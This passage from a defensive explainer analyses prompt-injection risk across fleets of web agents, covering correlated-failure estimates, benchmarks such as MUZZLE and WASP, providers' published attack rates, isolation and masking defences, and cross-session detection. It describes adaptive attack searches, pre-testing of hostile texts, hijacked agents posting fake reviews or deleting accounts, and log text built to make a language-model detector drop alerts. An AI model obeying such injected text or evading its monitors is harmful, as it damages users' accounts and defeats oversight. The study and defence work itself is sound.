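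The last two factors are easy to confuse. Some tests count an attack as successful when the agent starts to follow the attacker's instructions, and others only when it has done the damage. A success rate from the second kind of test already includes the last factor, so multiplying it by 60% would make the estimate too low. The 1% in Marlow's kettle example was this kind of rate, because it was based on reviews that agents had posted.

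Multiplying averages can also mislead when the factors depend on each other. Suppose half of the 5,000 exposed users let their agents act freely, and every hijack of those agents does harm. The other half approve each step, so only 20% of hijacks do harm, which makes the average 60%. If the attack hijacks 2% of the free agents and none of the supervised ones, the average hijack rate is 1%. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of 30 harmed accounts, but the attack harms 50.

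The formula counts one account per user. Marlow's users have connected an average of four accounts each, so an attack that used all of a user's accounts could harm about 120 accounts instead of 30. If hijacked agents also pass the attack on, the total rises further, by an amount that depends on the reproduction number.

### How correlated failure widens the range

The estimate of 50 hijacks is an average, and how much the actual number is likely to differ from it depends on whether the agents fail independently or together. If each of the 5,000 exposed agents independently has a 1% chance of failing, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 7. The attacker would then get between 36 and 64 hijacks about 95% of the time.

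Now suppose all the agents respond the same way to any given text, and 1% of attack texts work. Out of 100 texts, 99 hijack no agents and one hijacks all 5,000. The average is still 50 hijacked agents per text, but the worst case is 100 times the average.

An attacker can test texts on their own agent before publishing one. If each text independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tests 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works. Testing 300 raises the chance to 95%. An attacker who tests 100 texts and publishes one that works, if there is one, can expect about 3,200 hijacks and 1,900 harmed accounts, compared with 50 and 30 for an untested text.

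This calculation assumes that the texts succeed or fail independently of each other. A hundred rewordings of one idea will probably mostly succeed or fail together, so the attacker would learn less from testing them. Testing helps the attacker only because the agents fail on the same texts. If the agents failed independently, a text that hijacked the attacker's own agent would still hijack only 1% of the others.

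Real fleets probably lie somewhere between these extremes, since their agents share a model but have different tasks and permissions. The correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0 when agents fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. For n agents, this correlation multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Even a ρ of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 7 to about 50 for 5,000 agents. In a test with 20 agents, the same ρ would raise it by only 9%, which a provider could easily overlook.

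### The monoculture theorem

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a more general result about fleets of agents that share a model. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They adapt the mathematics of loan portfolios. A bank can spread the risk of problems that affect individual borrowers, but not the risk of a recession that affects all of them.

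In their model, the harm from agent k is:

harmₖ = aₖ × J + ξₖ

J is a shock common to the whole fleet, such as an injection that works on the shared model. It has size M with probability p and is otherwise zero. The loading aₖ is how strongly the shock affects agent k, and the theorem sets its average across a large fleet to 1. ξₖ is the harm from agent k's own mishaps. The theorem assumes that the ξₖ are independent of each other and of J, and that they share one distribution with average μ and finite variance.

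Nagaraj and Lee measure bad outcomes by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 5%, τ is 95%. If the shock is no more common than those cases (p ≤ 1 − τ), then as the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches:

M × p ÷ (1 − τ) + μ

The ordinary average is lower, at M × p + μ. Adding agents does not shrink the gap between the two, although it would eliminate the gap if there were no common shock.

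In the example of attack texts that work on every agent or none, M is one hijack, p is 1% and μ is zero. The formula gives 1% ÷ 5%, so in the worst 5% of cases an average of 20% of the exposed agents, or 1,000 out of 5,000, are hijacked. Counting gives the same result: among 100 texts, one of the worst five hijacks 5,000 agents and the other four hijack none, for an average of 1,000. If the agents failed independently, the average for the worst 5% would be about 65.

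With 500,000 exposed agents and separate failures, the average for the worst 5% of outcomes would be about 5,150 agents, or 1.03%, compared with 1.3% in the smaller group. Under the common shock, the average would still be 20%, or 100,000 agents.

The theorem assumes a common shock, so it cannot establish that a particular fleet is vulnerable to one. p and M have to come from tests. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and calibration as the central open problem. Their model also assumes that the shock arrives by chance. They drop this assumption in a later chapter on deliberate attacks, where a model shared by many agents becomes an attractive target. If the attacker's reward grows with the fleet and the cost does not, the loss per agent in the worst cases rises as the fleet grows.

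To conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk, they also assume that the harm is irreversible and that review comes too late to stop it. They acknowledge that the result weakens if review sometimes blocks the action in time. For web agents, the assumption fits stolen bank details, which nobody can take back once an attacker has copied them, better than it fits 400 false reviews, which a shop can delete.

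Using several models might not remove the risk either. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents on different models can still fail together if they react to one another and react more strongly under stress. Shopping agents that rely on reviews written by other agents might behave this way, though Nagaraj and Lee did not test any.

### WASP and MUZZLE

Two benchmarks for web agents provide some of the missing numbers. The first, WASP (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), extends VisualWebArena, the set of test websites that *AdInject* also used, and runs agents on working copies of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. The researchers wrote the attack texts themselves and chose by hand where to put them.

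*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 16% to 86% for WASP's attacks. But *MUZZLE* notes that these attacks typically led to only partial compromise, often through simple actions such as clicking an attacker's link. An estimate that used 86% as the rate of completed harm would probably be far too high.

*MUZZLE* automates the attacker's work. Its software first has the agent do an ordinary task and records which parts of each page the agent reads. It then picks a place where an outsider could write, generates text suited to that place and task, and runs the agent again. If the attack fails, the software determines whether the agent ignored the text or never saw it, and changes the text or the place accordingly. One successful search on the forum took about 15 minutes.

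The tests covered two open-source agents, Browser Use and Agent-E, and four applications: a code-hosting site (Gitea), a forum (Postmill), a marketplace (Classifieds) and a database management tool (Northwind). For each attack goal, such as deleting the user's account or posting a scam link, the researchers repeated the search five times. They recorded whether the agent adopted the goal and whether it completed it.

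| Agent and model | Application | Searches | Agent hijacked | Harm completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | Gitea | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | Postmill | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | Classifieds | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | From one application to another | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4.1 | Postmill | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Browser Use, Qwen3-VL-32B | Postmill | 15 | 9 | 9 |
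| Agent-E, GPT-4o | Gitea | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | | 100 | 71 | 44 |

The paper's figure of 44 attacks is the number of searches that ended in completed harm. Several of those searches achieved the same goal on the same site, so 44 is not a count of separate weaknesses.

Of the hijacked agents, 62% completed the harm, close to the 60% in Marlow's estimate, but the share varied from 27% to 100%. GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through an attack, especially before an irreversible step, while GPT-4.1 carried on to the end. The agent's design also mattered. Agent-E has one component that plans and another that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it could not monitor what the browser component did after being hijacked. A provider that changes its model or agent software should therefore measure the completion share again.

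The researchers also took texts that had already worked and ran each one ten times, on Gitea, Postmill and Classifieds. Agents completed the harm in 87% of runs with these texts, compared with 20% with WASP's fixed texts. This comparison favours *MUZZLE* because its texts were selected for having worked before. However, an attacker who tests in private would select texts the same way, so the 87% is the more relevant figure for a campaign. It suggests that success on one agent can predict success on another with the same model, software and task.

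None of the agents had dedicated defences against injection, and the models are now old, so the percentages don't apply to current commercial products. The attacker also needs to run a copy of the agent and observe what it sends to its model, which may be harder if the agent runs entirely on the provider's machines.

### What the providers' published rates count

Anthropic publishes more injection rates than its main competitors, according to a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety document that accompanies the model) covered attacks through the browser, computer use, coding and other tools. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no injection rate for its Gemini 3 models. A provider running agents on GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3 would therefore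 have found no browser rate in those documents for its estimate, though newer cards may contain one.

Anthropic's own figures use several units. Its post on prompt injection defences reports rates for browser use with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same model's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports the computer-use results for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Opus 5.

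| Model and setting | Attack success rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards | Share of the attacks the agent encountered, from an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8%, rising to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | Chance of success on 1 attempt without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt |
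| Opus 5, browser | 0% | Successful attacks across 129 test scenarios |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 2.0% | Chance of success within 15 attempts |

Anthropic's browser rate for Opus 4.5, 1.4%, is the easiest to use in the loss estimate because it counts only attacks that the agent encountered. At that rate, an attack that reached 5,000 agents would hijack 70. But the attacker in this test tries and combines many techniques, and the rate is an average over all the attacks that reach the agent. A campaign would use the best text the attacker had found, and the published average doesn't show how much more often that text would succeed.

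The rates for repeated attempts describe an attacker's chance of ever succeeding, so they cannot stand in for the share of users an attack would hijack. The 63% for Opus 4.5 doesn't mean that a hostile page would hijack 63% of the agents that read it. (It matches the 63% calculated earlier only by coincidence.)

These rates are also some evidence that successes cluster in scenarios that are much easier to attack than others. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 10 attempts 38% of the time and within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%. A fleet whose users often request tasks like those in the easier scenarios would be more exposed than the average rate would indicate.

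The 0% for Opus 5 is a large improvement over Opus 4.5's browser rate, though the two tests may not be identical. The true rate could still be above zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, no successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, or up to 115 hijacks among 5,000 exposed agents. But the scenarios are not a random sample, and a future attacker could use methods the test didn't include.

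The setting can affect an attack's chance of success as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts even without added safeguards. A provider that quoted this result for an agent working on ordinary websites would badly understate the risk.

Each new model also makes the old rates less useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. But in tests of coding and computer use without the usual additional safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. Injection rates don't cover such requests, so they can't be used to assess agents run by attackers. Anthropic announced two more models on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable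 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### A test procedure for a fleet

A published rate may not match the rate for a provider's own product, so the provider needs to test its own agents. It should use test accounts that it controls, and run the tests on copies of websites or on live websites with the owner's permission.

1. Choose realistic tasks. The provider can take common requests from its records, with personal details removed, and give the test agents the same memory, sessions and permissions that users have. The tasks should include fraud without hidden instructions. Wu and colleagues built such tests around shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email, and deceived agents in 67.5% of cases on average.

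2. Let the attacker adapt. Testers should change their texts after each failure, as *MUZZLE* does. A fixed set of texts is useful for comparing two versions of a product, but an agent may resist those texts and still fail against new ones.

3. Repeat the attempts. Models vary from run to run, so one failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The provider should record the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and separate repeats of one text from attempts with different texts.

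4. Try each text on many users and tasks. This shows whether the agents fail together, which tests of one agent at a time cannot reveal.

5. Record completed harm as well as hijacks. A tester should look at the website afterwards, because an agent's own report may be wrong. *MUZZLE* could check for a deleted code project, for instance, by confirming that its page no longer existed.

For the fourth step, Marlow could try 200 texts on each of 50 test users with different tasks, for 10,000 runs. Suppose 100 of the runs end in a hijacking, so the attacks' average success rate is 1%. The failures would look nearly independent if 100 different texts each hijacked one agent. But if two texts each hijacked all 50 agents, an attacker with either text could hijack almost every exposed agent with a similar task, even though the average would still be 1%.

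Marlow should therefore report the rate for the most successful texts as well as the average. It should then rerun those texts on new test users, because the best of 200 may have done well partly by luck. It should use the rate from this second test for an attacker who has tested texts in advance.

At five minutes per run, the full test would take about 830 hours of agent time, or a little over eight hours with 100 agents running at once. Marlow could repeat the full test when it changes its model and run a smaller test for minor updates.

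### What benchmarks miss about many users

No published benchmark appears to measure how one attack would affect thousands of users of the same product. *MUZZLE* tailors each attack text to one task, and its attacks between applications stay within one user's accounts. Anthropic's browser test gives the attacker a separate set of attempts in each environment. *AdInject* used one ad across many tasks, but it counted only clicks.

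Wu and colleagues come closer with 100 combinations of deceptive page, background knowledge and user request, in which agents could meet the same kind of deception while doing different tasks. They ran these on five open-source agent frameworks, all with GPT-4o. They write that a single page could cause thousands of identical unsafe actions. This is plausible given the deceptions' high success rates, but they did not test a population of users, and we cannot tell from the 67.5% average how many agents one page would deceive.

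Benchmarks also cannot show what share of agents would encounter an attack, because they send the agent to a page that contains it. On the real web, most agents would never visit that page. Estimating exposure requires usage records, which providers rarely publish, so outsiders can calculate how an attack would scale but not how many accounts it would reach.

Most benchmarks also score each run separately and then reset the website. This makes the tests repeatable, but it removes effects that build up across accounts. In a real online shop, a hijacked agent might post a false review, and another agent might read it and recommend the product to its own user without ever reading the attacker's text. If such reviews also raised the product's ranking, many more agents might find it.

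A provider could test this by running several hundred agents on one copy of a shop without resetting it between tasks. Most of the agents would have ordinary requests, and some would come across the hostile listing while carrying them out. Testers would then compare the final rankings, sales and messages with those from a second copy run without the attack. The difference would include harm to people who never used an agent, which the loss estimate leaves out.

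## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A provider can limit in advance what a hijacked agent can do by using ordinary software outside the model to enforce rules. These rules hold whatever the model outputs. Training and detectors make a hijack less likely, but when they fail, the agent still has all its powers. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, trace failures as different as prompt injection and memory poisoning to missing boundaries, and they favour boundaries that the system's structure enforces over written instructions to the model.

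The difference between a detector and a rule matters more for a fleet than for one user. If all of Marlow's agents share a detector, a text that gets past it once will probably get past it for every user whose agent opens the same page. Even if the detector catches 95% of hostile texts, an attacker can test texts in advance to look for one it misses. A rule can also have a gap that exposes every user, but an attacker can't create one just by rewording a text.

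### Which sessions the agent gets

An agent can't act in an account it isn't logged in to. Marlow's agents can usually compare kettles without using any of a user's four connected accounts, because shops show their prices to anyone. An agent that browses logged out can't post a review as the user, so the kettle attack fails even if the listing hijacks the agent.

If the task does need an account, perhaps for a member's discount, Marlow can load only that session. In the earlier estimate, an attack that harmed 30 users could reach about 120 of their accounts, but loading one session per task would reduce that to 30. *Mind the Web* also reports that fewer kinds of attack applied to a remote browser that saved nothing.

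The mailbox needs the most caution because it receives password resets and one-time codes, as the Comet attack showed. Marlow could give the agent access to it only for email tasks, or have the agent use a separate address for deliveries and bookings.

These limits require users to log in more often, and they interfere with tasks that need two sites at once, such as tracking a package from an email. They also don't protect an account that the agent has open. For example, an agent sorting someone's email needs access to the mailbox, where a hostile email can reach the agent.

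### Why ordinary browser isolation is not enough

Modern browsers apply the same-origin policy and also use site isolation, which means they run different websites in separate processes, each with its own memory. If a hostile page exploits a bug and takes over its own process, it still can't read a bank's page in another process.

An agent has to work across these boundaries, so some part of its software needs access to all the sites. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum et al.) examines that software in two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions, one of which had six million users. These products separate the user's requests and the agent's operations from the processes that display web pages, and pass messages between the two.

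The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the process running one hostile page. From there, the attacker could send the agent a forged request or retrieve stored data such as past conversations. All nine products were vulnerable. In one demonstration, the attacker obtained a paper that the victim had submitted through a conference website and sent phishing emails in the victim's name.

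Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would not prevent this, because the forged request arrives as if the user had typed it. Lee and colleagues recommend that the software verify where each request came from and restrict which stored data a page's process can read. The attack requires a serious browser bug, but such bugs are fairly common. Between January 2023 and December 2025, researchers disclosed on average at least one Chrome flaw every two months that let attackers run code in a page's process. The study did not include the agents of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show whether they have the same weakness.

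### What content reaches the model

A provider can screen web content before the agent's model reads it. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that Perplexity has published for this purpose. The detector prepares the raw page, runs a classifier on it in parallel to label content as harmless or malicious, and combines the results cautiously. If it finds an attack, other software intervenes before the agent continues.

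The researchers also built a test set of 14,719 sample pages based on material from a browser agent with millions of users. They added harmless decoys that resemble attacks, so a detector can't do well just by flagging hidden text. Detectors trained on simpler, one-line attacks missed many attacks in these pages. Large reasoning models may detect more, but they slow the agent down.

The test measures whether a detector classifies a page correctly, not whether an attack on the agent succeeds. False alarms are another problem. If Marlow's agents opened five million harmless pages a day and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would interrupt users 50,000 times a day. Perplexity published its detector, so other providers can use it, but attackers can also test their texts on it in private.

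Masking removes the risky content instead of judging it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, hide every part of a page that the site's owner can't vouch for:

1. The site's owner labels the parts that contain outsiders' material, such as reviews, comments and advertisements. On GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, 15 to 30 labelling rules per site were enough.
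2. Before the agent's model receives the page, software replaces each labelled part with a numbered placeholder.
3. If the task requires something from a hidden part, the agent puts a question to a second model, which reads that part alone. The agent also specifies the form of the answer: yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a short list.
4. Software checks that the answer has the specified form and passes only the answer back.

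A hostile review can make the second model give a wrong answer, but it can't pass written instructions to the agent. The guarantee therefore covers the agent's control flow, meaning which steps it decides to take. It holds only if the site's owner is honest and every untrusted part is labelled correctly. If a shop labelled its customers' reviews but not its sellers' descriptions, the kettle listing would still reach Marlow's agents.

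The guarantee doesn't cover false information. In one attack the researchers devised, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project. The agent checks the hidden project names one by one, gets a false "yes" for the attacker's project, and invites the colleague to that one. A single hostile review does less harm, because the second model reads each review separately and a hostile one can corrupt only the answer about itself. But a campaign that posts 400 false reviews could still distort the overall result, even for masked agents.

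Masking also makes some tasks harder. An agent that can receive only numbers, dates and fixed choices can't report which new feature a customer has requested. For these tasks, the researchers let the second model return text that the user had approved, and the agents then completed as many GitLab tasks as they did without masking.

Few websites label their content for this purpose today, so the researchers had a language model infer the labels from the page's structure, with all the text removed. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% of them on Booking.com, and 8.5% on GitLab. On a popular site, one missed group would expose every agent that opened the page.

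Chrome uses a coarser rule, which Google described in December 2025. According to Nikolić and colleagues, Chrome lets the agent access data only from sites relevant to the user's task and withholds frames from unrelated origins. A hostile advertisement in a withheld frame can't hijack the agent, because the model never receives it. The rule doesn't distinguish a shop's own text from its customers' reviews, since both come from the same site.

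It also misses outside content that isn't in a frame. Many sites load scripts from advertisers and other companies. These scripts can write into the site's page, and the browser treats what they write as the site's content. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, recorded which script created or changed each element on 1,270 home pages. The browser's usual method attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself, and 86% of the pages contained at least one such element.

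### What the model is trained to ignore

Providers train their models on examples of attacks, rewarding them for continuing with the user's task. This has a measurable effect. Nikolić and colleagues found that the original WASP attacks no longer worked on recent models. After they strengthened the attacks, partly by having another model revise them after each failure, 17% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without other defences. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions reduced this to 8%, though the difference could be partly chance because there were only 12 attack goals.

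Resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another, so a provider that tests only one kind could overestimate how secure its agents are. In *Prismata*, Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) ran agents on GPT-5.4-mini, and only one of 42 WASP attacks succeeded. But agents using the same model interacted with malicious pop-ups in 85.5% of attempts on average.

Training adds little overhead while the agent runs, but too much of it could lead a model to ignore legitimate directions, such as a form's instruction to fill in every field. It also does little against ordinary fraud, such as Guardio's fake shop.

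### Which actions the software allows

Software can still block an agent's action after hostile text has hijacked the model. Chrome passes each proposed action to a separate model that receives no web content, so a hostile page can't give that model instructions directly. The separate model could still approve a harmful action by mistake. For the kettle listing, this check would be the more important of Chrome's two protections, because the listing and the review form are on the same site. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Iqbal measured how many attacks Chrome's design stops.

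Prismata gives the agent only the powers that the current task needs. It processes each page as follows:

1. A model reads the user's request, but no web content, and decides whose content the task needs: the site developer's, other users', hosted sellers' or external companies'.
2. For each button, link and form field, a model decides whether the task needs it. The model receives the request, the element and the chain of containers around it, but nothing else on the page.
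3. Another check works down through those containers one layer at a time to identify who wrote the content. A heading such as "Reviews" usually comes before the reviews themselves, so the check can mark the section as users' content before it reaches any hostile text. Nothing inside a container can receive more trust than the container.
4. Ordinary software removes content the task doesn't need, makes some of the rest read-only and rejects any action beyond these permissions.

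The guarantee is that hostile text can influence a button's permission only if the text lies in that button's own chain and nothing before it signals untrusted content. Villa and colleagues found this arrangement in 94 of 90,408 cases on real pages, about 0.1%. The guarantee does not rule out a model granting the wrong permission by ordinary mistake.

For Marlow, this would mean an agent comparing kettles couldn't use the review form, as long as the model had correctly classified the form as unnecessary. The listing could still lead the agent to recommend a poor kettle, because recommending a kettle is part of the task. Prismata also works only on text, so it doesn't protect agents that use screenshots.

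Iqbal's system, INTACT, restricts each element of a page to its own normal function:

1. As the page loads, software records which company's script created or changed each element.
2. The model considers one element at a time. It receives the user's request and a list of the steps planned so far, but no text from other elements.
3. Software ties any step the model proposes to that element and rejects steps the element doesn't support, such as clicking on plain text.
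4. Software asks the user before acting on an element that a third party created or changed.

Under these rules, a note on the page can't make the agent press a button elsewhere, even if the model obeys any instruction it reads. The guarantee applies to one page at a time and assumes the website is honest. The rules also treat anything the site's own server sends as the site's content. A link inside a customer's comment could therefore count as the site's own, and the agent could follow it without asking.

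| Defence | Attacks tested | Success without it | Success with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content masking | Strengthened WASP attacks on GitLab | 17% | 0%, or 6% with one wrong label | 5% to 84% more per task |
| Prismata | Three kinds of malicious pop-up | 85.5% | 0.7% | Completed tasks fall from 29.9% to 26.6% when there is no attack |
| INTACT | Attacks inserted into copies of 1,091 real pages | 73.1% | 12.8%, each stopped at a request to the user | Planning takes 83 seconds instead of 2.5 |

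These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attacks and models differed. Iqbal instructed the model to obey injected commands, so his 73.1% is not a normal hijack rate. The test is still useful here because it shows what the software prevents once the model has failed to resist.

INTACT roughly doubled the cost of planning a task, to about half a cent, and Iqbal estimates that running more of its steps in parallel would cut the time to about 12 seconds. A language model used to compare the plans flagged 3.7% of tasks as losing necessary functions under isolation, but nobody carried out the plans. INTACT's planner also can't compare values in different parts of a page, which a user comparing kettles would need it to do. Prismata added 47% to the cost of running 20 tasks, even though it reuses many of its decisions on similar pages.

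All three systems rely on the site owner being honest, so they offer no guarantee on a fake shop. Wu and colleagues built Supervisor to handle deceptive pages. It adds two checks before an agent acts. The first compares the page's claims with information the agent already has, such as a bank's real web address. The second compares the proposed action with the user's goal, and might stop an agent from downloading a file when the user wanted to read reviews.

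Supervisor reduced attack success rates by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to the running time. If that reduction applied to the average success rate of 67.5% in the tests, about 15% of the deceptions would still succeed. The difficult cases are probably those in which nothing clearly contradicts the page. For example, a survey that offers a prize might plausibly ask for a bank card number to pay it, and a user who requested the survey may not have said whether that is acceptable. Because Supervisor doesn't stop every attack, a page that it wrongly accepts could deceive many users' agents in the same way.

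### Which actions need the user's approval

Software can pause to ask the user for approval before a payment, a password change, a public post or a message to someone new. If it always waits for an answer, a hijacked agent can't complete these steps alone. The protection then depends on whether users recognise a bad request.

Iqbal found that if INTACT requested approval only for third-party elements, 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks would need none. Among the other 112 tasks, 58 involved a dialog from a service that manages cookie consent, and 22 involved a web address that belonged to the site but looked like another company's. Most of the tasks that needed approval would therefore involve a trivial request, which could teach people to approve requests without reading them.

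The attacks that reached the user in Iqbal's tests were also harder to recognise than an obvious order. In 101 of the 140 cases, the agent proposed clicking a planted "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. Iqbal did not test whether people would approve the click. If 5,000 of Marlow's users each received such a request and 10% approved it, the attacker would succeed 500 times. Because users decide separately, an attack is unlikely to get past all of them at once, as it can when they share a detector, but a plausible request may still deceive many.

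Approval requests can help more when they name the specific action and appear just before the harm would occur. A user learns far more from "Post this five-star review from your account?" than from "Allow this shop?" In the masking system, a user who has to approve text can see the agent's question, the source material and the proposed answer, and can edit the answer before the agent receives it.

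Approval rules have to cover every route to the same result. Zenity's Atlas attack, for example, got around OpenAI's block on the purchase by using Amazon's shopping assistant. Requiring approval to click "Buy" would not have stopped this, but requiring it for any spending might have, if the software had recognised the request to the assistant as a purchase. Marlow's €50 threshold leaves a similar gap because thousands of small purchases can go through without approval. Asking before every public post would be only a small inconvenience to Marlow's users, because few people who request a price comparison also want to publish a review.

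### The dispute over logged-in use

Providers already offer agents that work in logged-in accounts, and they justify this by pointing to layers of defence. Hostile text may have to get past a detector and a trained model, and the user may then have to approve the action. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach for practical web agents. OpenAI, in a statement that Iqbal quotes, compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". On this view, a provider should reduce the risk and respond quickly, much as banks do with fraud. A provider can also update all its agents at once, although Perplexity's first fix for Comet shows that a quick update may be incomplete.

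The layers help more if they fail on different texts. Suppose a detector misses 5% of hostile texts and the model, on its own, would obey 5% of them. If the two fail independently, one hostile text in 400 gets past both. If they fail on the same texts, one in 20 does. A detector and a model trained on similar examples could well fail on many of the same texts.

Researchers who want stronger rules don't think security should depend on the model resisting attacks. Iqbal argues that software outside the model has to control what an agent reads and does, because content on a web page can sway the model. Nikolić and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt can get past defences that lack formal guarantees. Neither Iqbal nor Nikolić's group asks providers to withdraw logged-in agents, but their arguments imply that it is too early to give a general agent standing access to someone's accounts.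 The masking system, Prismata and INTACT are research systems that assume the website is honest, and none of them covers every attack.

The providers' case is reasonable for an agent with one shop session, a low spending limit and actions the user can reverse. It is much weaker for an agent that always has the user's mailbox open while it reads unfamiliar websites. Correcting the detector after an attack doesn't undo the exposure of emails or one-time codes the attacker has already read, and in a large fleet those may belong to thousands of people.

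## Detecting and stopping a campaign across accounts

Suppose 5,000 Marlow users ask their agents to resolve a problem with a recent order from the same large seller, and every agent opens the seller's delivery page. Hostile text on the page gets 2,000 of the agents to post reviews praising the seller. The reviews differ in wording and mention real features of the products.

Any one of these sessions would raise little suspicion, because the user did buy something, the request was broad enough to cover a review, and the agent posted only one. In the earlier kettle example, even a single record looked odd because users had asked only for a comparison. Here the evidence is in the totals. If agents normally post a review in 2% of such tasks, 5,000 tasks should produce about 100 reviews, not 2,000.

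Marlow wouldn't have to wait for all 5,000 agents to read the page. Among the first 50 to read it, about 20 would post a review, where one would be normal. If tasks were independent and the 2% rate held everywhere, the chance of even ten reviews from 50 readers would be about one in 20 million. Most false alarms would therefore come from ordinary events rather than chance, such as a shop offering customers €5 off for a review.

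### Signals that connect sessions

| Signal | What the provider compares | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared source page | The text that agents read before acting, including advertisements and saved notes | Many tasks lead to the same popular page |
| Similar departures from the request | Actions that users didn't ask for, or that are rare in tasks of that kind | A redesigned website confuses many agents in the same way |
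| Same destination | The seller, payee, email address or website that receives the praise, money or data | A big sale, or a well-known charity |
| Timing | Bursts of similar actions, and the delay between reading and acting | A morning rush, or tasks scheduled for the same hour |

Each signal is weak alone, so a provider has to combine them. Marlow could start with an unusual rise in one type of action, group those actions by destination, and look for text that most of the agents taking them had read. If 90% of those agents had read a certain comment and only 1% of other agents had, the comment would be the likely source.

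One advertisement can appear on hundreds of sites, so page addresses alone won't always reveal a shared source. Marlow could also store a hash, a short code computed from the text, for each block of outside content. An attacker can defeat exact matching by rewording every copy, but usually still needs the money or praise to reach a limited number of destinations. An agent may also act on a note it saved from a page it read weeks earlier, so the provider needs a record of where each note came from.

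When attackers run the agents themselves, the agents may be doing what they were asked to do, with no shared web page as the source of their instructions. The provider therefore has to look for similar requests and shared destinations across accounts.

### A test of attacks split between sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether a language model could find attacks spread over many sessions. The benchmark contains 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, set in workplace roles such as customer support and software operations. In one attack, someone makes a series of requests that each resemble routine work. They ask an agent what data it can access, have it read and summarise a configuration file over several later sessions, and finally have it send the summary to an outside address.

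The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined the records in three ways. The single-session judge read one session at a time. The full-log reader received every message in order. The memory-limited reader received at most 50 entries, which separate software had selected as the most unusual.

Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect by having a stronger model reword the messages in sessions that the single-session judge had flagged. The model kept details such as web addresses and file names, and stopped rewording a session when the judge no longer flagged it or after six attempts.

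| What the model read | Original attacks caught, of 26 | Reworded attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on 14 harmless cases that resemble attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| Up to 50 selected entries | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The full log contained all the evidence, and even the longest log filled less than 15% of the space available for the model's input. Azarafrooz attributes the poor result to dilution. After the rewording, most sessions looked like authorised work, and the model judged the whole log to be routine activity with a few oddities. It missed six attacks that the single-session judge still caught. Selecting 50 entries removed much of the harmless material before the model read anything.

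A log can also contain text aimed at the detector. The benchmark includes messages that look harmless separately but form a prompt injection when software joins them into one log. Other messages contain the claim that the earlier activity was an authorised drill. If the detector drops an alert because of such a claim, Azarafrooz counts the attack as missed. A provider that uses a language model to examine its records should make sure that nothing in those records can cancel an alert.

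The difference between 19 and 14 is only five attacks, and Azarafrooz treats the numbers as a rough indication because their margins of error overlap. The data are synthetic, and all the models came from Anthropic. The 19 also includes attacks the reader recognised at any point, possibly after the damage was done.

This test differs greatly from a live fleet of web agents. The attacker in the benchmark writes messages directly to the agents, whereas in Marlow's review campaign honest users write the requests and the hostile text is on a page. Each attack log contained 22 to 40 messages, while a large fleet might complete millions of tasks a day. One of the five reworded attacks that escaped all three methods involved agents that coordinated without any obvious link between them, which is perhaps the closest case to the campaign's 2,000 separate reviews. Counting reviews for each source page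 might detect that campaign more reliably than asking a model to read the records.

### Linking sessions to one attacker

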